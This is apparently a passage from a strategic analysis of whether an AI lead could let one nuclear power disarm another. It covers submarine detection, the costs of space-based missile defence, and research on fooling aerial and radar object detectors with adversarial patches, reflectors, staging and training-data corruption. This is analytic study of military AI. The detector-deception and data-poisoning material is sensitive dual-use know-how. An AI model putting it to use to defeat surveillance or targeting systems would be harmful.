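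Submarines also distort the Earth's magnetic field, and existing sensors can detect this from about a kilometre away. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could do it from 6 km. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, a sensor has to be 216 times as sensitive to detect it from six times as far, which also makes the sensor easier to fool with a magnetic decoy. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, however, argues that machine learning could combine quantum sensors with ordinary ones to reduce false alarms and turn faint signals into tracks good enough for targeting. That would be most useful near places submarines must pass through, since a range of a few kilometres covers very little open ocean.

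Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to submarines. Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of drones to find and follow missile submarines. It notes that sending data through deep water in real time is still a distant prospect, so a drone might have to either surface to report or use an underwater relay station. A drone that surfaces may lose the submarine it was following.

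Batteries also limit how far drones could trail a submarine. Stefanick describes a Chinese study of a large drone that, even with an improved power source, could travel about 2,800 km at 9 km/h but only 560 km at 19 km/h. Drones would therefore have to work in relays, without knowing in advance where the submarine would go. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones if they could signal each other over 10 km, but Stefanick thinks a signal that loud would probably give them away. With a range of only 5 km, it would take 400,000. Cheap robotic factories might build that many, but more factories would not help the drones signal each other quietly.

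An attacker could avoid all of this by attaching a tracking device to the submarine in port, but the device's signal would have to be strong enough to receive from a distance, and the submarine's own navy could then detect the signal too. The navy can also inspect the hull with robots before each patrol.

### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Other researchers expect submarines to lose their protection eventually. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, concluded that in most circumstances the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s, making submarines detectable. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks this could happen in the mid-2030s, once AI combines data from many kinds of sensors and works without tiring.

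The Australian forecast conflicts with Stefanick's less than it seems, since his 20-year forecast runs to 2045. The harder disagreement is over whether more sensors and better processing will keep improving detection, or whether noise and decoys will prevent further gains. Stupples is right that an AI could combine clues that mean little separately. But this works only if the clues are independent and some of them come from the submarine, and a good decoy can produce several false clues at once.

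AI could also bring these dates forward. If military research ran ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, the research expected between 2020 and 2050 would take three years. A detection method that researchers had expected in the 2050s could then arrive while the laggard still had today's submarines. This is the best argument against relying on Stefanick's and Sanchez's timescales. It weakens their physical arguments much less, because faster research can find a new detection method only if one exists.

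Cote (2019) points out that people have repeatedly feared or hoped that new technology would make the oceans transparent. He considers the current fears as unfounded as the earlier ones, "at least from a US perspective". His conclusion may not apply to other countries' submarines, because American submarines are quieter than most and have far more ocean to hide in.

The limits respond to better AI as follows.

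| Limit on the search | What a larger AI lead could change | What could still defeat the seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Faint sound | Extract what existing software misses; design better hydrophone arrays | Too little information in the recording |
| False contacts | Recognise wrecks, sea life and poor decoys | A decoy that matches a submarine on every available sensor |
| Large search area | Predict patrol routes | Random routes and too few hunters |
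| Disturbed water seen by radar | Recognise fainter patterns | A slow, deep submarine that leaves no clear pattern |
| Underwater drones | Let each drone navigate and follow by itself | Short battery life, noise and weak underwater communication |

In each row, better AI brings the seeker closer to a limit, but nobody knows how far below that limit today's systems are. A completely new sensor could raise the limit, but the leader would then have to build and deploy it.

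### How the required lead depends on who is behind

If the United States were behind in AI, China would have to search the open Atlantic and Pacific, an area that Stefanick estimates is at least ten times that of a bastion. The search that took 240 days would take more than six years there, so China would need a surveillance network across whole oceans, which is the hardware case of the timing model. The United States would see the network being built and could prepare jammers and decoys before it was finished, so a lead of a year or two would probably not be enough. If no sensor can reliably detect a slow, deep submarine, no lead would be enough. American submarines are easier to find as they leave port, but the navy escorts them there.

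China would be in more danger as the laggard, mainly because it keeps so few submarines at sea. If only one is on patrol and an American attack submarine is already following it, the United States needs no further lead in AI to find it. Estimates vary on how noisy China's submarines are. A retired American naval intelligence officer quoted by Stefanick said in 2018 that they are "not so loud" that the US Navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

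A short AI lead could matter here because the United States already has the attack submarines and hydrophones. If new software improved detection by 6 decibels, an attack submarine could follow its target from twice as far away and be harder to expose. The US Navy might install the software within months, while China would need years to build quieter submarines. China could respond fastest by sending more submarines to sea and surrounding them with decoys, which depends more on crews and maintenance than on advanced AI. Sending ten attack submarines to China's bastion and ten to Russia's would use 40% of the 50 that the United States had in 2022, and the navy would need many of the same submarines to defend Taiwan and its own aircraft carriers.

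Russia has quieter submarines than China and more of them, so it depends less on keeping up in AI. Its weak point may be its decoys, because a recording that fools today's sonar software might not fool software several years more advanced. If Russia's own AI is years behind, as Pimpale expects, its navy may have no way to test whether the decoys still work.

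## Cost and construction estimates: missile defence and the time it takes to build

If a missile submarine escapes the search, the leader's last chance is to shoot down the missiles it fires. A defence that stopped 99% of warheads would let through ten out of 1,000, but on average fewer than one of the roughly 64 on a surviving Russian submarine. Pimpale accepts that stopping an intact arsenal remains implausible, so he judges missile defence only by whether it could stop retaliation that a first strike had already weakened.

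Missile defence has more public cost estimates than any other part of a disarming strike, because the United States is trying to build a national system. President Trump ordered the system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025.

### Interceptors on the ground

The existing American system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. They try to hit warheads in midcourse, when the warheads coast through space for 20 minutes or more. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55% chance of success. Four shots at one warhead would raise that to about 96% if the misses were independent, but 44 interceptors could then engage only 11 warheads. Firing six at each of 64 warheads would take 384 interceptors and give about a 59% chance of stopping them all. At $70 million each, the interceptors would cost about $27 billion, excluding silos.

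A superpower could afford that today. Decoys are the bigger problem, because a light balloon travels along with the warhead in space, where there is no air to slow it. If each warhead had nine convincing decoys, the leader would need 3,840 interceptors, costing about $270 billion. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop even a few North Korean missiles, lists such countermeasures among the unresolved difficulties.

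Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor to about $3 million, so 3,840 of them would cost $12 billion. But each one now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, so the silos would add $81 billion. He suggests housing several interceptors together and having each rocket carry dozens of small kill vehicles, the devices that hit the warheads.

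He also suggests firing a laser at each object to vaporise a little of its surface, which would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Better AI could help the leader interpret the results, but the leader couldn't test its software on decoys that the laggard had never flown.

### Why one missile takes thousands of interceptors in orbit

The leader can avoid most of this by hitting missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their engines are burning, before they release their warheads. Ground-based interceptors are usually too far away, so most proposals keep interceptors in orbit. The United States studied this in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles, and FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the present programme as more or less the same idea 35 years later.

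An interceptor in low orbit can't stay above one place. If it can reach a missile 1,000 km away, it covers about 0.6% of the Earth's surface at any moment, so on average only about one interceptor in 160 would be close enough to a given launch. Always having one in range takes more than 160, because the interceptors are never perfectly spaced. The American Physical Society's figures below are for one interceptor per missile.

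| Type of missile and time allowed to decide | Interceptors for one missile | Interceptors for ten launched together |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel, no time to decide | 400 | 4,000 |
| Liquid-fuel, 30 seconds | 500 | 5,500 |
| Solid-fuel, no time to decide | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Solid-fuel, 30 seconds | 3,600 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuel missiles are harder to stop because they burn out sooner. An interceptor has about 120 seconds to reach one, compared with 220 for the liquid-fuel missile in the study. In that time it can travel about half as far and cover about a quarter of the area, so the leader needs about four times as many interceptors.

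Allowing thirty seconds for human judgement would require the leader to have 20,000 extra interceptors against ten solid-fuel missiles. Better software could avoid much of this increase by recognising a launch faster. But a leader that had just started a nuclear war would expect retaliation anyway, so it could decide beforehand to shoot at anything the laggard launched. The laggard could exploit that policy by launching cheap rockets to use up the interceptors.

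The number of interceptors needed also depends on how quickly a submarine fires, since new interceptors drift into range about every 200 seconds. At one missile a minute, the rate Pimpale gives, a submarine would launch four missiles in that time, and 14,400 interceptors (3,600 per missile) could stop everything it fires. If the crew could fire every 15 seconds, it would launch 14 missiles in that time, and the leader would need about 50,000 interceptors. These figures apply only if no interceptor fails. They are also for orbits that stay within 45 degrees of the equator, and Russian submarines patrol much farther north.

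### The $20 billion estimate

Pimpale allows for 10,000 interceptors per missile, or 100,000 for a salvo of ten, which is more cautious than the physicists' figures. His prices are far more optimistic. He assumes that an interceptor weighs a tonne, that launches cost $100 per kilogram, and that AI cuts the price of each interceptor to about $100,000. Building all 100,000 interceptors would then cost $10 billion, and launching them would cost another $10 billion.

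In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the aims of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of that would go on 7,800 orbiting interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. CBO based its estimate on its own design because the Pentagon hasn't published its design.

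| | Interceptors | Total cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 7,800 in orbit at a time | $743 billion over 20 years, with replacements | $22 million |
| American Physical Society | 5,500 | $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch | $18 million to $33 million |
| Pimpale | 100,000 | $20 billion to build and launch | $200,000 |

Lamb and Grego (2025) estimate in *Golden Dome* that building and launching 40,000 interceptors would cost about $1 trillion, or $25 million each. They also led the American Physical Society study, so their figure is not an independent check on that study. The agreement with CBO is also weaker than it looks, because the physicists took their prices from a 2012 National Research Council study that CBO also used in its 2025 estimate, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Todd Harrison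 of the American Enterprise Institute came closest to Pimpale's numbers. His most ambitious case has up to 85,400 interceptors and costs about $6 trillion, according to Futurism's *Sky Based Pie System*.

Nearly all of the difference between Pimpale's lower cost estimate and CBO's has to come from cheaper hardware. CBO assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, five times Pimpale's, yet launches make up less than 5% of its total. At CBO's price of $22 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion.

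SpaceX's Starlink satellites suggest how much of that saving is possible without advanced AI. The American Physical Society puts their planned cost at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. At that rate, Pimpale's 100,000 tonnes would cost $300 billion. AI would have to cut the cost by another factor of 15 to reach $20 billion, even though an interceptor needs engines and sensors that a communications satellite doesn't. The society also notes that the Pentagon has never bought a whole system at such commercial prices, and that cheap commercial hardware is often less reliable, which may be unacceptable in a missile defence.

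The $20 billion pays only for the first set of interceptors. They have to orbit at low altitudes, where the thin air drags them down in about five years. Pimpale's constellation would therefore need 20,000 replacements a year, which would cost $4 billion at his prices or $440 billion at CBO's. A leader could skip the replacements if it planned to strike as soon as the constellation was ready, but would have to keep paying for them to use the constellation as a standing threat.

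### When both sides' costs fall

Pimpale bases the argument in his shorter article on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 to 1 against the defence. AI then cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, making the ratio 10 to 1 in the defence's favour. That is a hundredfold cut, but in the same article he predicts that AI will make military hardware only about ten times cheaper.

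The missile still costs $1 million because Pimpale assumes that AI doesn't lower the laggard's costs. If AI divides the leader's costs by *a* and the laggard's by *b*, the ratio of the leader's costs to the laggard's is multiplied by *b*/*a*.

| Old ratio | Leader's cost cut | Laggard's cost cut | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 10-fold | none | 1 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 10-fold | 5-fold | 5 to 1 |
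| 10 to 1 | 100-fold | none | 1 to 10 |
| 10 to 1 | 100-fold | 50-fold | 5 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100-fold | none | 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100-fold | 50-fold | 500 to 1 |

If the laggard's savings are half as large as the leader's, the ratio only halves, however cheap everything becomes. The laggard might save less for reasons unrelated to its AI, because nuclear missiles need fissile material, which better engineering won't make much cheaper. This wouldn't limit its savings on decoys, which need no fissile material.

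A starting ratio of 10 to 1 is also far too favourable to interceptors in orbit, because it compares one interceptor with one missile. The American Physical Society estimates that adding a $20 million missile to a salvo would force the defence to spend about 1,000 times as much. CBO's figures give nearly the same result, with 780 interceptors per missile at $22 million each, or about $17 billion. Even at Pimpale's prices, 10,000 interceptors would cost $2 billion for each added missile, so the leader would still spend 100 times as much as its rival after all the savings from AI.

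The leader's first strike improves this cost ratio. If it destroys 95% of the laggard's missiles, the laggard has to buy 20 missiles for each additional one that survives, so the ratio falls from 100 to 1 to 5 to 1. Destroying 99% would bring it to 1 to 1. Interceptors therefore look affordable mainly when the leader has already found nearly all of the laggard's submarines and launchers. Surviving missiles also add less to the leader's costs if they are in different regions or launch more than 200 seconds apart than if they launch in a single salvo.

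A rough calculation converts the ratio into the lead needed to overcome it. Suppose AI halves both sides' costs every year and the laggard follows the same path some time later. The leader would have to be about 2.3 years ahead to overcome a ratio of 5 to 1, and about 6.6 years ahead to overcome 100 to 1. If costs halved every four months, which would be extraordinarily fast for hardware, nine months would be enough for 5 to 1 and a little over two years for 100 to 1. A seven-month lead would improve the ratio by a factor of 1.5 if costs halved every year and 3.4 if they halved every four months.

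Costs can't keep halving forever, though. Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of their spending AI could replace. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Cutting costs tenfold would also require eliminating 68% to 80% of production costs, which include technicians, materials and components.

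Components may also become somewhat cheaper, because their prices include a lot of engineering work. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000, while its parts may cost only a few thousand. Defence products also carry extra costs for paperwork and security clearances. A tenfold cut in cost is therefore plausible, but a hundredfold cut would also need nearly free production. Once both countries' costs approached those of materials and manual work, a longer AI lead would no longer make the leader's interceptors cheaper than the laggard's missiles.

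### What AI can speed up

Pimpale thinks building the defence would take three to five years. The American Physical Society expects design and construction to take a decade or more, and any large expansion to take about as long again. Defense Daily's *The Golden Dome* reports that the Pentagon plans to run a first test in 2028 and to take about a decade to field a system. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told Congress that the final design might leave out interceptors in orbit, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

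AI could shorten a ten-year programme considerably. It can write guidance software, compare thousands of designs and simulate most intercepts before anybody builds a rocket. If half of the ten years went on this work and AI did it ten times faster, the programme would take about five and a half years, close to the top of Pimpale's range. But the leader would still need real flights to find what the simulations missed, and would need another launch if a kill vehicle failed in orbit.

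Production and launches would take up most of the remaining time. Pimpale says that these, rather than design, determine how soon the system is ready, and that mass production relies on practical knowledge that AI may not have. Building 100,000 interceptors in three to five years means finishing 55 to 91 a day. They would weigh 100,000 tonnes, more than 30 times the planned weight of the 12,000 Starlink satellites in the physicists' comparison. SpaceX's Starship is supposed to carry 100 tonnes, so launching them all would take 1,000 flights, or about one every day or two.

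Because each interceptor lasts five years, there is also a minimum launch rate. A country launching 20,000 a year would have 100,000 in orbit just as the first ones began to fall. At 10,000 a year, it could never have more than about 50,000. A country whose factories were too slow would never reach the number it needed, however far ahead its AI was.

### Factories against AI

The country with the better AI may not have the better factories. Pimpale thinks that slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial strength, which he considers critical for building chips and powering data centres. That strength could also help China build weapons.

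Suppose a project takes two years to design and four years to produce without advanced AI. The leader's AI cuts the design to six months, while the laggard's cuts it only to a year. If the laggard has twice the leader's factory capacity, production takes it two years instead of four, so it finishes in three years and the leader in four and a half. The laggard also has less to build, since a few hundred missiles or decoy rockets could force the leader to add many thousands of interceptors.

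Robots could make the starting size of each country's industry even more important. If robots build more robots and factories, output can double repeatedly, and a country that starts with twice the capacity is one doubling ahead. Suppose the laggard has twice the leader's capacity, but the leader starts this process seven months earlier. If output doubles every year, the leader has grown only 1.5 times by the time the laggard starts, so the laggard still produces more. If output doubles every four months, the leader has grown 3.4 times and has overtaken the laggard. Factories would need minerals, power and trained people, which makes doubling in four months very hard to believe.

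None of this helps Russia much, since it lacks China's AI and industry. If China led in AI as well as manufacturing, the United States would have to worry about both advantages at once.

### The laggard's counters

The laggard can make the leader's missile defence inadequate before it is finished. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* (2026) points out that an adversary who knows a system can stop ten missiles will know to launch more than ten. CBO thinks Russia and China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the forces they already have. A disarming strike would leave them with far fewer missiles, so to overwhelm the system afterwards they would need to protect more of their missiles from the strike or make each one harder to stop.

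Surviving launchers would be harder to defend against if they fired together. At 3,600 interceptors for each launcher, twenty mobile launchers firing at the same moment within range of the same interceptors could require 72,000. Crews that had lost contact with their commanders could still fire together if they had orders to launch at fixed times. Writing those orders would take days and require no AI, but the orders would also increase the risk of a launch by mistake.

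Missiles that burn out faster would take the laggard years to develop, but countering them would cost the leader more. Pimpale notes that as new Soviet missiles burned out sooner, in some cases inside the atmosphere, American designers changed their planned laser and beam weapons to destroy warheads as well as missiles. Decoy rockets would probably be quicker to make, since they need only look like real missiles for a minute or two. A laggard with near-frontier AI could test its decoys against its own sensors. The American Physical Society also lists sudden manoeuvres during the boost phase and jammers that fly with the missile as countermeasures. A warhead that explodes when an interceptor hits it could blind the sensors watching the next missile.

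The laggard could also attack the interceptors. The best time would be while the first few were going up, because destroying them could stop the leader from completing the constellation. Doing this in peacetime might start the war the laggard wanted to avoid. Waiting is risky too, since the leader's first strike would probably destroy many of the laggard's anti-satellite weapons, as Pimpale argues. The interceptors would also make good anti-satellite weapons, which the leader could use to destroy the laggard's early warning satellites at the start of its attack.

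Some weapons would avoid a defence designed for long-range ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles stay in the atmosphere, and a ship near the coast could fire a short-range missile that never flies high enough for some defences to intercept. Pimpale thinks that existing air defences could stop most cruise missiles and that few ships or aircraft would survive to launch them. He is also doubtful about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, because it can attack only the coast and nobody has confirmed that it works. Hypersonic gliders manoeuvre on the way down, but they launch on ordinary rockets, so orbiting interceptors could still hit them during the boost phase. Gliders are also heavy, so Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads.

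### Building in plain sight

Pimpale accepts that nobody could hide a boost-phase constellation or a large field of ground interceptors, and that earlier build-ups led rivals to add warheads and better decoys. The American Physical Society adds that missile defence protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals react to it immediately. *Dome of Delusion* (Moric, 2025) also counts the effects on other countries among Golden Dome's drawbacks.

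In the timing model, this is the hardware case, so a laggard that starts work early can finish its decoys during a three-year build-up even if its AI is a year behind. The leader could still outpace those counters, as Pimpale expects, if it needed only new software, which it can send to satellites already in orbit. Outpacing a faster-burning missile is much harder, because the leader then has to build thousands more interceptors.

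The laggard would have less warning if the leader already made satellites and rockets in bulk for civilian use. The leader's factories could switch to interceptors without years of visible preparation, and the laggard might not understand the change until the first tests. If this cut the visible build-up from three years to one, a laggard that needed 18 months to build decoy rockets would be exposed for at least six months, even if its AI were as good as the leader's.

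## Experiments and analysis on deceiving AI that searches for weapons

Dummy launchers, false radio traffic and recorded submarine noise protect the laggard only if they fool the leader's AI. The laggard would have to design them with AI that is some months behind, but that may be enough, because creating a deception can be much easier than seeing through one. Researchers have begun to measure how easily they can mislead software that analyses images taken from above.

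### Geist's fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. He expects it to produce "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes as deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike. If Geist is right, AI could keep deterrence working even as it improves the search for weapons.

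Karadeniz argues in part that no machine can have total awareness of an enemy's forces, because reasoning under uncertainty has limits. One such limit is missing information. If a launcher and a decoy look the same to every sensor, even a perfect AI can only guess which is which.

Another limit is the number of explanations an AI might have to consider. Suppose a truck carrying a missile and an identical empty truck drive into a tunnel and come out again. A satellite can't tell which is which, so there are two possible histories. Each further meeting doubles the number, and after 40 meetings there are about a trillion. If an AI had to check every history, a lead in AI would help very little, because a system that worked 1,000 times faster could keep up for only about ten more meetings.

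The same example shows a weakness in the argument. The seeker doesn't need to know the trucks' history, because after 40 meetings there are still only two trucks, and it can destroy both. The confusion protects the missile only if there are too many trucks to hit or the seeker loses track of where they are. Also, computer scientists call a problem intractable when its hardest cases take too long to solve exactly, but software often finds good answers to such problems, as it does when delivery companies plan routes. The hider would have to make sure its own case was one of the hard ones.

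Deception can also help the attacker, since the leader could use the same tools to disguise its preparations or feed false readings to the laggard's warning sensors. Reviewing *Deterrence under Uncertainty* in New Scientist, Simon Ings describes Geist's future as one that favours neither side but backs "those who seek to confound" (quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book). Before a strike, the attacker could well be the one seeking to confound. Once the strike begins, though, confusion mostly helps the victim, because the attacker needs certainty about every target.

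Ings also describes fakery as cheap and effective. Experiments on overhead images support this only in part.

### Patterns and reflectors

A detector is software that finds objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score. Researchers have known for more than a decade that carefully designed patterns can make detectors fail. Most of their tests are digital, meaning they add the pattern to an existing image. In a physical test, they print the pattern, put it on a real object and photograph it.

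Early physical tests of printed patterns meant to fool aerial object detectors gave opposite results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from 40 to 60 metres up. The patterns cut the detector's confidence by 25% to 85%, but the team had designed them for that detector and for the two places where they were tested. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from about 120 metres. They tried each pattern on four versions of a detector, so the deceiver knew the model in only some of the tests. The patterns were "entirely ineffective". The Jeep raised dust, passed behind trees and reflected the sun, which seems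 closer to the conditions on a launcher's patrol.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran digital tests on a detector they knew. A pattern around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86%, and one on the roof cut it by 73%. Random patterns in the same places cut it by 21% and 29%, so some of the effect came from cluttering the scene. In their physical results, which Du and colleagues had already published, the roof pattern generally worked better. Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern on the ground loses its effect when it is slightly out of line with the car. A hider that relied on digital tests might therefore choose the wrong method.

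Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found less benefit for the hider. They simulated aerial images of vehicles carrying a decal designed to fool detectors, using only colours their printer could reproduce, and compared the results with those for an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors, one of which they had used in the design, the adversarial decal hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary one. They also printed the decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles, where it failed in all 21 photographs taken from the equivalent of the simulated heights. With so few photographs, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, so the test doesn't rule out the 12% they had found in simulation.

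The decals work less well at a distance because the camera blurs their details. Against a model that Shrestha and colleagues knew, they succeeded 69% of the time at 19–30 metres but 4% of the time at 50–63 metres. Their design assumed pixels 5.6 centimetres wide, which makes a two-metre decal about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same decal would be about seven pixels across. A missile launcher has room for a much larger pattern, but a human analyst might notice one that is large and bright.

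A hider could fool the seeker far more often if it knew exactly which photograph the seeker would take. When Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, even patterns limited to printable colours worked every time, compared with 42% for a single decal used on all of them. But a launcher can't use a separate pattern for each image, because its paint stays the same whichever satellite photographs it.

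Radar matters more than cameras in the search for launchers. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal reflectors on and around military vehicles. Four reflectors made a recognition program name the wrong type of vehicle in 69% of cases when the deceiver knew the program but not the radar's viewing angle, compared with 7% for randomly placed reflectors. When the deceiver knew the exact angle, the figure reached 99%, although only on the images used to design the deception. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a real hider would often know the angle.

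The reflectors could help a launcher pass for another kind of vehicle, but they wouldn't hide it, so they wouldn't protect it from a seeker that destroyed everything of the right size. Lemeire and colleagues also say that nobody has published a validated flight test of such an attack on radar.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, altered the images of ships in radar image files. This raised the share of ships that a known detector missed from 4% to 41%, and raised false alarms from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The false alarms would also help a hider, because the seeker would have to check them. A real hider would have to produce the same effect with a precisely matched jamming signal, which the researchers did not attempt.

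| | Sensor | Type of test | Did the deceiver know the model? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Camera | Physical | Yes | Confidence fell by 25% to 85% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Camera | Physical | In some tests | No useful effect |
| Woo and Lee | Camera | Digital | Yes | Confidence fell by up to 86% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Camera | Simulated, then model vehicles | In some tests | Almost no added effect on detectors; none of 21 photographs |
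| Lemeire and colleagues | Radar | Simulated | In some tests | 69% of vehicles misnamed when known |
| Zhang and colleagues | Radar | Digital | In some tests | 41% of ships missed when known, up from 4% |

None of the three 2026 papers includes a test against a defended detector. Existing defences include programs that find a suspicious pattern and remove it from the image before the detector runs. Woo and Lee also suggest comparing successive video frames, because a pattern that hides a car in one frame may produce odd results over several. Shrestha and colleagues think their coarse printed decals might be harder for some defences to find than the usual digital patterns, but they call this an untested hypothesis. The published success rates therefore apply only to undefended detectors, and a military seeker would presumably have defences.

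### From a weaker model to a stronger one

Some of these experiments come close to testing whether a deception made with a weaker model works on a better one. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decal with one detector and a small model called SegFormer-B0, which labels every pixel as vehicle or background. They then tried it on other models that label pixels. For each model, the table shows how many vehicles it found without the decal but missed with it.

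| Model | Relation to the design model | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Older design | 78% |
| CLIPSeg | Finds whatever a written prompt describes | 43% |
| FCN-R50 | Older design | 21% |
| SegFormer-B0 | The design model itself | 15% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Different design | 6% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Different design | 4% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Larger version of the design model | 2% |

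The most relevant comparison is between the two SegFormers. The deception made on the smaller model largely failed on the larger one, which lost only about a ninth as many vehicles. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with radar images of ships. They designed their alterations on a medium-sized version of YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, and report that, at least in image files, the alterations also worked well against larger versions and against YOLO11, from 2024.

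Results for other pairs of models are just as mixed. In radar simulations by Lemeire and colleagues, reflectors placed to fool one small program fooled another, AlexNet, 77% of the time, more often than they fooled the program they were designed for. Reflectors designed on other programs usually worked less well against programs they weren't designed for. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, claimed that patterns placed around a target to fool one aerial detector also work well against others.

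Better recognition also does not reliably make a model harder to fool. Of the five models that Lemeire and colleagues tested, MobileNetV2 was the least accurate on ordinary images, at 98.8%, but it resisted deception best. CLIPSeg, which can look for almost anything a user describes, lost the second-largest share of vehicles in the table, after DeepLabv3-R101.

A model can also seem harder to fool than it is. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked UPerNet-Swin-T with full knowledge of how it worked, they succeeded 0.5% of the time, hardly better than with an ordinary decal. After they corrected problems in their method, the rate rose to 6% against the same model. A seeker that tests its software with weak deceptions could wrongly conclude that the software is safe. Better AI could help the seeker by inventing better tests.

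The models in these experiments are small programs that each do one job, and they can't reason about why a truck would have a strange pattern on its roof. A more general AI might treat the pattern itself as suspicious, which is a good reason to expect more capable AI to be harder to deceive. But none of the experiments compares two leading general-purpose AI systems released six months apart, so they don't show how much difference a few months of progress would make.

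Access to the leader's detection software may matter more than the length of the leader's AI lead when a laggard paints patterns on its launchers to fool that software. If the laggard stole the detector, it could design patterns against it directly, however far behind its own AI was. Otherwise, it would have to test patterns on a substitute and hope that they also fooled the real detector. The leader could also secretly retrain its detector just before an attack, and the laggard wouldn't know that it needed to repaint its launchers. A pattern that exploits a flaw in one program is therefore poor protection, even against a rival with no AI lead.

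A decal with only a 2% success rate would still probably save at least one of 100 launchers from a single search, as in the earlier decoy example. But repeated searches quickly reduce this protection, since even a decal that works 78% of the time has only about an 8% chance of working on ten independent images in a row.

### What the seeker has to learn from

Detectors learn from labelled examples, and the side searching for weapons has few of the right kind. The dataset that Zhang and colleagues used contains almost 40,000 images of ships, whereas China has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Lemeire and colleagues note that labelled radar images are scarce because of cost and secrecy, so programs are likely to learn the peculiarities of their examples instead of what the targets have in common. Hartnett and colleagues found no obvious public dataset even for one Jeep in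 a desert, so they used three that only roughly matched.

Testing the software also takes a lot of data. The printed decal failed in all 21 photographs, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 13%. By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that a seeker misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000 would require it to recognise about 3,000 without a mistake. A strike on 100 launchers needs roughly that level of reliability. Thousands of photographs of the same trucks at the same bases would not be enough, because they would not be independent tests.

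Even a perfect test result would apply only to peacetime, because the hider can keep its wartime methods secret and stage what the seeker sees. Suppose a country always puts the same kind of cover on its launchers when satellites are overhead. The seeker's software may learn to treat the cover as a sign of a launcher, and every peacetime test would confirm the link. In a crisis, the army could move the covers from the launchers to ordinary trucks to mislead the software.

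Staging requires no access to the seeker's computers. To corrupt the data directly, a hacker or spy would have to change labels or insert altered images so that the software learned to ignore something it should report. This could be more precise than staging, but the seeker can guard against it by keeping its original images on a separate system and checking for changes. Those checks would not detect staging, because images of a staged scene are unaltered.

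Better AI might need fewer examples. A person can often recognise a vehicle after seeing one photograph, and a sufficiently capable AI could presumably do the same. The seeker can also train on artificial images. Hartnett and colleagues describe an earlier RAND project that collected most of its images from a video game to test whether software trained on them would work in the real world. But artificial images can include only the disguises the seeker has thought of. An AI several months ahead might think of more disguises, but it couldn't be sure which ones the hider would use. Geist discusses the difficulty of adapting AI to military deception in War on the Rocks' *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an interview about his book.

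The seeker has one lasting advantage: it can keep its old images. A decoy that fools this year's software may not fool next year's, and the newer software can use the archive to work out which shelters held real launchers. The hider's deceptions therefore have to work against future AI as well, unless the hider changes its shelters and habits often enough to make the archive useless.

### Fooling several sensors at once

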